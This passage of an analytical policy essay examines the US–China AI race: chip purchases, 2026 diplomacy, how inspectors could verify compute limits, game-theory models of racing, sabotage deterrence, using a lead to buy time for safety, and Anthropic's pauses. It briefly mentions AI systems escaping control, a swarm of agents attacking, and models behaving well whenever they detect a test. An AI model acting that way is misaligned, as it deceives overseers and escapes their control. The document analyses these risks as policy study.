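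China's chip purchases are harder to interpret. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a license. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him explaining that China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. A government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world would presumably want every good chip it could get. But Beijing may not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad.

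The emphasis on applications might also be a result of the chip shortage. A country that can't train the largest models has good reason to concentrate on using smaller ones well, and it might shift its focus if it had more chips. Governments can change their priorities quickly. Stalin turned a modest wartime atomic program into a crash program within two weeks of Hiroshima.

There is good evidence that some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence and that their government wants a strong AI industry, but much less that the government is making an all-out effort to get superintelligence first. This weakens the case for hurrying but doesn't refute Amodei, because a China content to follow could still end up ahead if everyone in front of it stopped.

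### What Beijing and Washington have agreed to

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said, within days of one another, that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition with China, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown. Amodei and Altman wanted the US government to coordinate the slowdown with the Chinese government, and Altman suggested that Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

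Neither government was interested in an AI slowdown. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the United States needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hinder sound global governance of AI.

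Many in China also suspected that American calls to slow down were a trick. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, so it's better evidence of the official line than of independent opinion. Still, the suspicion isn't absurd, since Amodei wants both to slow down and to deny China chips.

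Ten days later, Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". This is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about superintelligence. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi offered to continue the dialogue and to work together against the misuse of AI.

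By November the plans were slightly more specific. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing models. After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. This extends Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

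These agreements have little substance. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers.

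The Shenzhen talks count against the claim that China in particular would refuse limits. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules there, while Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. But Xi hasn't offered to slow down either, and endorsing human control requires very little of him.

Whether China would accept a limit probably depends on where it is set. Beijing has a reason to refuse a halt at today's level, which would keep China behind for as long as the treaty lasted, while Washington has a reason to refuse a cap well above that level, which would let China catch up. The United States could offer access to chips in return for inspections, but it would then be giving up the main tool Amodei wants it to use to stay ahead. The American and Chinese presidents are due to meet again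 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How inspectors could check a limit

A treaty would be worth little if either side could secretly break it. Inspectors can't see how advanced a country's software is, so most verification proposals focus on compute. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are easier to detect than software.

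Yonadav Shavit worked out one such system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from Google DeepMind. Inspectors first need a register of advanced chips, which they can build by tracking them from the few factories that make them. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The developer keeps a record of each large training run, including the data and several intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and check that these match a run the developer has declared. They can also repeat small parts of the run to make sure the record is genuine.

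Random checks can detect cheating even when inspectors examine only a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a country secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors examine 300 chips at random. The chance that they miss every chip involved is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, even if the country has millions of chips.

But this calculation covers only chips that the inspectors know about. A country could smuggle chips, hide some it had before the treaty, or make them in a secret factory. A data center with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 15 megawatts of power, about as much as some ordinary factories use. Satellites and spies would have a much better chance of finding a center that uses a gigawatt.

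A fixed limit would also weaken as developers learned to do more with less compute. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a run just under the limit could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. Inspectors could lower the limit every year, but they would need to know how efficient the best secret methods were. Counting compute also doesn't show whether a model is safe, or whether a company is using AI on its permitted chips to design the next AI.

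Today's chips don't keep the records that Shavit's system needs, so manufacturers would have to change them. Each side would also fear that the inspectors would steal its secrets. Inspections would have to cover American data centers too, and American companies and officials who worry about Chinese espionage might find inspections as hard to accept as Beijing would.

Amodei is therefore right that no enforcement mechanism exists, but building one might still be possible. Inspectors could probably detect training runs as large as today's largest, but they might miss smaller ones. How dangerous that is depends on how much someone can achieve with a small run and very good methods.

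### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of how competition between teams building AI affects safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. If the winner chose a care level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of being safe and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

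The teams also have a level of *enmity*, which measures how much they mind losing. It ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. People who believe autocratic dominance would be exactly as bad as misalignment therefore have an enmity of 1.

If both teams know how capable they are, the leader's level of care is

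care = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. With an enmity of 1, it chooses a care level of only 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, its care rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. With an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be as careful as possible and there is no risk.

The middle case shows why. The leader's care level is 0.4, so the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below 0.2, which gives the follower less than a 20% chance of winning safely. If the follower lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of safe AI. The follower values that outcome half as much as its own safe victory, so it is worth the same to the follower as a 20% chance of winning safely. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking. It would gain if the leader were any more careful, so the leader stays at 0.4.

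Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can make a race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the risk of disaster is 50%. If both know each other's capabilities and their own, the risk averages 67%, because teams that know they are close also know that taking slightly less care over safety could decide the race. Inspections that showed each side how close the other was, without restraining either, might therefore increase the risk.

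The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure care or enmity on such a scale. The model also leaves out agreements and assumes that safety work always slows a team down. Its most useful result is that a team with a lead can be more careful without falling behind, but hostility between teams reduces that benefit. Amodei wants to increase the lead, and he could lose some of the benefit if his strategy also makes the two sides more hostile.

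### When both sides would rather be careful

Abraham and colleagues model the decision whether to race at all. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace ("careful") and an accelerated one that neglects safety ("fast"), and one of them is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it first gets a benefit A and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one is careful, its chance falls to x. If either goes fast, both suffer a loss c, which stands for shared dangers such as misalignment, new weapons of mass destruction and war.

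When its rival is careful, a country that goes fast improves its chance of winning from 50% to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the country has to weigh it against the cost. If

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful.

In an example with invented numbers, the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a fast one. Going fast is then worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the shared harm is only 10, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first.

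| | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| United States careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| United States fast | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

The United States does better by going fast whatever China does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if China is careful, and 50 instead of 30 if China goes fast. China reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 50, when both could have had 60 by being careful.

Now suppose both countries come to fear misalignment more than losing, and the shared cost rises to 40.

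| | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| United States careful | 60, 60 | 0, 40 |
| United States fast | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

If China is careful, the United States now wants to be careful too, because 60 is better than 40. Neither side has a reason to cheat, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable. If China goes fast, the disaster may happen anyway, and the United States would rather go fast and get 20 than be careful and get 0. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*, in which each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

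In this model, a country needs a certain level of confidence that its rival will be careful before it will be careful itself. That level is the value of going fast divided by the shared loss, here 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. If the loss were 200, a 10% chance that the rival would be careful would be enough. Verification helps by making each side more confident, and the more both sides fear misalignment, the less reliable it has to be.

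The fear of autocratic dominance has the opposite effect. If Americans think a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe, their payoff from losing might be −100 instead of 20. Going fast then gains them 0.25 × 200 = 50, more than the 40 they lose by it, so the United States races whatever China does. China would have been happy to be careful, but when it sees this it races too, because it prefers 20 to 0. Fear in one country is therefore enough to make both race. Someone who warns of both misalignment and autocratic dominance gives a reason for restraint and a reason to race, and the result depends on which fear is greater.

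There is some evidence that people reason like this. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about how Washington should respond to China's progress toward AGI. Participants who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind wanted to take action against China's AI program. In September 2026 neither Trump nor the Chinese Foreign Ministry sounded more afraid of misalignment than of losing, so the first table probably describes the present better than the second.

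Abraham and colleagues also consider a game in which the countries choose repeatedly until someone builds AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because a country that cheats then faces the consequences for longer. Suppose the numbers are those in the first table and each country picks a pace and sticks to it. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, restraint holds only if being careful brings in about 1.1 more per round than racing alone, for example because safer products sell better. If the chance is 50%, being careful must bring in 10 more.

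Countries can sustain restraint even when cheating would benefit them in the short run, but only if they can detect cheating and respond by racing forever afterward. An agreement would therefore have been easier to sustain ten years ago, and it gets harder the closer AGI seems.

The assumption that the cost is the same whether one country races or both do is important and doubtful, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. Two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one. If a second racer would add more than 20 to the cost in the second table, the United States should stay careful even if China were racing, and "they would keep going" would not be a sufficient reason for Americans to do the same.

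### Alternatives to winning

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose deterrence through sabotage. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country that saw a rival about to gain control of the world through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centers. Knowing this, neither country would try for dominance.

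In the RAND model's terms, the threat of sabotage lowers the faster country's chance of winning. If the careful country's chance rose from 25% to 40%, going fast would be worth only 8 in the first table. That is less than the cost of 10, so restraint would become stable.

An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a government threatens nuclear retaliation for an attack it would know had happened, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Governments would therefore have to judge from the outside how close a secret project was to a decisive lead. The threat would be useless if they waited too long, but acting too early could start a war over a project that would have failed. A country could also hide its data centers or spread the work among many. Because sabotage is easy to carry out secretly, it could also easily be blamed on the wrong country.

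In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluate the proposal. Mazarr's later *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, assurances about their intentions and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Resilience is also central to Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy. They think much of the race's danger comes from the expectation that the first country to build AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A more resilient country would have less to fear from coming second. In the first table, if the loser got 70 instead of 20, going fast would gain a country 7.5, again less than the 10 it would lose.

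This strategy is attractive partly because the United States could begin it without Chinese consent, and because a country that feels safe has less reason to attack or to race. But it works only if a country can defend itself with somewhat inferior AI. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a year or less could be decisive, the country that is behind may have no way to defend itself. The strategy also would not stop anyone from building an AI that escapes control.

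A negotiated halt would deal with misalignment most directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Countries would have to put even fairly small groups of advanced chips under monitoring. The draft also restricts research into more efficient methods, which would otherwise soon make the limit ineffective.

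These restrictions make the treaty harder to evade but also harder to accept. Governments would have to police research that anyone can do with a laptop, and people would wait longer for the medicines and scientific advances that AI might bring. Chips would also be a problem, because if countries kept making and stockpiling them during the halt, whoever broke the treaty could race ahead very quickly.

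Sabotage requires the least trust and a halt the most, but failed sabotage could start a war. Rideout, in which governments make their countries more resilient, seems the least risky place to start, and it doesn't rule out the others. Governments could meanwhile test inspections on something modest, such as a shared register of the largest data centers.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

In the second table, each country races only because it expects the other to. A leader who announces a race gives the other country reason to expect one, and so could cause it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could discourage caution and cooperation even if no race existed.

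Something similar happened during the Cold War. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

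Abraham and colleagues note that countries that arm for their own security often threaten others without meaning to, particularly when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. This kind of misunderstanding is especially likely with AI, because nobody can tell from outside a data center whether the AI inside is looking for weaknesses in its own country's networks or another country's.

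But the essays can't have created the competition by themselves. China published its plan to lead in AI in 2017, and the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, four months before Altman's essay. American companies would also compete with one another if China had no AI industry. The Global Times article shows that Chinese commentators noticed Amodei's September essay and read it as a plan to protect the American lead. This is evidence that such essays increase distrust, but not that they made any Chinese laboratory speed up.

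A warning about a race would be useful to democracies if China were secretly making an all-out effort. But the evidence for such an effort is weak, and, judging by the models, mistaking a cautious rival for a racing one can do great harm. Amodei could reduce that harm by saying under what conditions the democracies would stop trying to stay ahead, because an offer to slow down is hard for Beijing to believe when it comes with a promise to keep China behind.

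## Using a lead to buy time for safety

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want democracies to develop AI quickly, but both think that hurrying could end in disaster. They argue that a country with a large lead can slow down when AI becomes dangerous, use the time to make the technology safe, and still finish first. If a rival were close behind, the country would risk being overtaken by slowing down.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worries mainly about the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes much faster than human researchers could manage. If the United States had a lead of about two years over China, it could use part of that lead for safety during the explosion. It might wait six months, or move much of its computing power from making models more capable to making them safe. With a lead of only two months, he thinks, it would have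 no margin and would almost certainly race ahead for fear of China.

Amodei calls this spare time a buffer, and would get it mainly by denying chips to autocracies. In January he thought this could hold them back for a few years at most, because after that they would make their own chips. Anthropic adds that a close race could also make governments reluctant to regulate AI, for fear of falling behind.

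This argument is the best answer either man has to the charge of wanting a reckless race, because it holds that moving fast now would allow more caution later. It is also consistent with the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a bigger lead allows more care. But a lead only makes AI safer if several other conditions hold.

### What has to go right

To use its lead to buy time for safety, a government has to know how large the lead is. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. Leads in AI are also hard to measure, and a theft could wipe one out. A government that misjudges its lead will either delay longer than the lead allows or rush unnecessarily.

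The leader also has to recognize the dangerous stage when it comes, because slowing down too early wastes the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter calling for one, would have come too early. That year's models could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers can learn plenty from today's models.

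Faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents changed his mind in 2026. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. But OpenAI's swarm did little damage, and someone else could take the same attack as evidence that the danger is still far off. Later warnings may be no clearer, especially if models behave well whenever they detect a test.

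America's lead over China is also hard to use because it doesn't belong to any one company. If Anthropic waits for six months, OpenAI or Google may overtake it long before a Chinese laboratory does, and the country will reach the dangerous stage almost as soon as it would have without the wait. In January Amodei gave this problem a single sentence, which left the race between companies to "a common legal framework" of standards and regulation. By September he had made dealing with it one of his three steps, and he warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support. Competition law generally doesn't let rivals agree to hold back their products.

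Finally, researchers have to learn enough in the time they get. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if companies used it for alignment work, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He may be right, but nobody knows how fast the risk would fall. If Tegmark is right that companies are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it, one year might barely reduce it.

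The length of the lead is also a problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". In May, Anthropic said the lead was "at least several months". Several months is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants, and might not even cover Aschenbrenner's six months. Democracies would have to lengthen the lead or get China to slow down as well. Amodei recommends trying both, although lengthening the lead makes it harder to get China to slow down.

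### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A coalition of democracies has an 18-month lead. If it spends none of that time on safety, there is a 20% chance that its AI escapes control, and every 12 months it spends halves that risk. But the chance that an autocracy overtakes it rises linearly with the time spent, from 5% at zero months to 50% at 18. Any autocracy that overtakes the coalition goes on to dominate it.

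Let *m* be the chance of misalignment, *d* the chance that the autocracy overtakes, and *w* how bad autocratic dominance is compared with misalignment. Then

expected loss = m + (1 − m) × d × w,

where a loss of 100% means that misalignment is certain. The formula includes (1 − m) because it no longer matters who is ahead once AI has escaped everyone's control. If the coalition spends 12 months and the two outcomes are equally bad, for example, the loss is 10% + 90% × 35%, or 41.5%.

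| Time spent on safety | Chance of misalignment | Chance that the autocracy overtakes | Loss if dominance is equally bad | Loss if dominance is a quarter as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 24% | 21% |
| 12 months | 10% | 35% | 41.5% | 17.9% |
| 18 months | 7.1% | 50% | 53.5% | 18.7% |

If an autocratic victory would be as bad as misalignment, the coalition should rush, because each month of care makes misalignment slightly less likely and an autocratic victory much more likely. If an autocratic victory would be only a quarter as bad, the coalition should spend about a year on safety.

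With these numbers, it should spend none of its lead on safety if dominance is more than about 56% as bad as misalignment. If dominance is half as bad, it should spend about six weeks, and if it is a tenth as bad, the whole 18 months. Two governments could therefore agree about China, chips and the technology and still make opposite choices because they disagree about how bad dominance would be compared with misalignment.

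Using a lead to buy time for safety is awkward for Amodei and Aschenbrenner. The worse they think autocratic dominance would be, the more reason they have to build a lead and the less reason to give any of it up by slowing down. Someone who considers dominance as bad as extinction might sacrifice a great deal to get a lead and then never use it for safety.

The result also depends on how much ground the coalition loses by waiting. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* relies on a US slowdown to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less to distill or steal. Suppose that for this reason the chance of an autocracy overtaking rises only to 20% when the coalition uses up its whole lead. If the outcomes are equally bad, the loss is still 24% if the coalition doesn't wait, but it falls to 22.7% with a six-month wait, then rises to 23.5% with 12 months and 25.7% with 18.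 Under these assumptions, the coalition should wait about six months, although it gains little by doing so. Better security against theft can therefore reduce the risk of waiting even if it doesn't lengthen the lead.

### Whether companies slow down when they are ahead

The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason for the Manhattan Project, but in late 1944 Allied investigators found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. By then the project was also meant to help win the war against Japan, and it didn't slow down. Joseph Rotblat is the only one of its scientists known to have left on grounds of conscience. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, compares the AI race to the Manhattan Project and fears that governments afraid of falling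 behind will tolerate catastrophic risks.

AI companies have at least promised to do better. The policy Anthropic adopted in 2023 defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

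On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped the pledge partly because an executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* says that Anthropic will no longer pause if it believes it doesn't lead its competitors. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

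Anthropic's new rule applies the buffer argument to individual companies: a company should slow down if it is ahead and keep up if it is not. This is reasonable if one company's pause would only give the lead to a less careful company. But if every company followed the rule, at most one would have to slow down at any time, and it could avoid doing so by deciding that it wasn't ahead. The rule also concerns a lead over other American companies, which is much smaller and less stable than a lead over China might be.

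Companies have sometimes held back finished models. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then started one by releasing ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's decision gave up a commercial advantage and delayed the race by only a few months.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 achieved more, because the selected partners could use the model to repair their software before attackers had a comparable one. The makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic used its lead well, since defenders wouldn't have had this head start if a less careful company had built such a model first.

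But restricting who can use a model is different from developing the next one more slowly. *America First*, an essay on how to pace AI, notes that companies can delay making new capabilities public without slowing their internal progress very much. By Amodei's own account, AI began to advance drastically faster that summer. A restricted release mainly protects people from dangerous customers, and much less from an AI system that escapes control inside the company that made it.

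The best evidence that a company will slow development comes from November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, and during this work it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

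Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading doesn't prove much, but it counts against the idea that shareholders would punish any delay.

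This is a small-scale example of the behavior the buffer argument predicts. Anthropic was ahead, thought that a dangerous stage was approaching, and spent time and people on safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in September that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for everyone to slow down, and doubted that the industry should police itself. Karpf's doubt is fair, because a general slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's position. But under the buffer argument, the leader is the one that can slow down without falling behind, so Anthropic's position doesn't show that Amodei was insincere.

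### How much is 14 days worth?

The same announcement included a "waiting period". For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

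The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before AI is beyond Anthropic's power to stop. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total.

By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months. That is close to the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a big difference, but probably more than America's present lead allows. Researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited, so the waits would use up less of the lead than this, but they would also gain less time for safety.

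Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whatever its competitors do, since a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how likely that destruction is. In the worked example, if the risk of misalignment started at 60% instead of 20%, the coalition should wait about eight months, even if an autocratic victory would be just as bad as misalignment. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

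Another objection is that getting a lead may use up the time the lead is supposed to buy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but defends it because a leading company has more influence over how others behave. For instance, he asks job candidates who choose Anthropic for some safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place.

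Mowshowitz's point also applies to countries. If the effort to get ahead makes the dangerous stage arrive a year sooner, using a year of the lead for safety only makes up for the year that was lost. Chip controls have less of this problem because they can lengthen a lead without speeding up the leader. That makes them a better way to gain time for safety than building models as quickly as possible.

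### Making everyone wait

Many of the people who build these systems doubt that companies will slow down enough on their own. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that society might need "the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do it. They noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. When Amodei and his rivals endorsed a slower pace in September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture.

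Anthropic's delay partly answers Sacks, but a law could achieve more because no company would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying it. The law Amodei proposed in June would have independent testers examine models above a certain size before release. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates research and so makes the other three worse.

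A test before release comes too late for some of these dangers, since a company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it. Amodei's November proposals would therefore require companies to assess the risks of internal training runs. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as calling for a block on "the training or deployment" of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

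Such a law would also give someone outside the companies the hard job of recognizing the dangerous stage. An agency that could lengthen the waiting period would in effect decide how much of the country's lead to use up, so it would need good estimates of both the lead and the danger. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

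Amodei argues that America's lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in the essay, agrees. They are probably right about precautions that take weeks. A longer pause would be harder to start, because the fear of losing to China will be strongest when AI is about to become decisive, which is also the time to slow down under the buffer argument. Congress could make this easier by setting the length of the pause in advance, while a delay of a few months still seems acceptable.

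## Whether democracies would be safe holders of dominant AI

If the entente worked, democracies would gain the lead in AI, keep it, and use the extra time to make AI safe. A few elected governments, and the companies that supply them, would then have the power that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want to keep from autocracies. The strategy makes sense only if this would be much less dangerous than autocracies having that power.

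Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second only to the CCP among those who might use AI to seize power, and he doesn't claim that democracies would be safe holders of dominant AI. He bases the ranking on how much AI each actor has, how much political power it starts with, and whether it has a history of repression.

Amodei worries about democracies because their usual protections work best when repression requires many people. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army as a police force. With AI, officials who wanted to break these rules would need fewer subordinates, any of whom might refuse or talk to a reporter. He adds that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

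He still wants to arm democracies, and compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also turn on it. The comparison is too reassuring, because a doctor can treat an autoimmune disease, while nobody outside a dominant coalition of democracies would be strong enough to restrain it.

Amodei put AI companies fourth, which he admits is awkward for the head of one. They have the models, the people who understand them best and, in some cases, hundreds of millions of users whose opinions they could try to shape. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

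### Where Amodei would draw the line

Amodei's rule is that democracies may defend themselves with AI "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The rule is clearest on surveillance and propaganda aimed at a government's own citizens, which he considers entirely illegitimate.

Amodei doesn't think existing law is enough to prevent mass surveillance. The American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation against this, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

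The rule is harder to apply abroad. Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". That could easily include covert propaganda of the kind Russia aims at democracies. Such propaganda might break the rule by making democracies more like their adversaries, but Amodei's red line concerns propaganda at home.

Autonomous weapons and strategic advice are harder still, because democracies have good reasons to want both. Ukraine, for example, needs to build drones to defend itself against them. Amodei therefore asks for caution and oversight, possibly by branches of government other than the executive. Strategic advice may be the hardest to oversee. A drone army needs factories, which people can see, but a president could ask the same AI adviser how to deter China and how to stay in office after losing an election.

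In June, Amodei proposed four legal safeguards, which he also wants the coalition's other members to match. They are outside oversight of autonomous weapons, a ban on using those weapons at home, a ban on buying citizens' data in bulk, and a right to AI for anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty. That AI would have to be at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. To oversee the weapons, a court or legal panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate authority.

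The ban on buying data is the most straightforward of the four safeguards, since an ordinary law would close a known gap. The off switch would work only if the president couldn't disable it, and whoever trains the weapons decides what they recognize as legitimate authority. None of the four directly addresses propaganda or a leader's use of an AI adviser to plan a seizure of power.

Amodei also wants checks on AI companies. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He thinks the industry should look for stronger arrangements than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

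### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The American government tested some of these limits in a 2026 dispute with Amodei's company. The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

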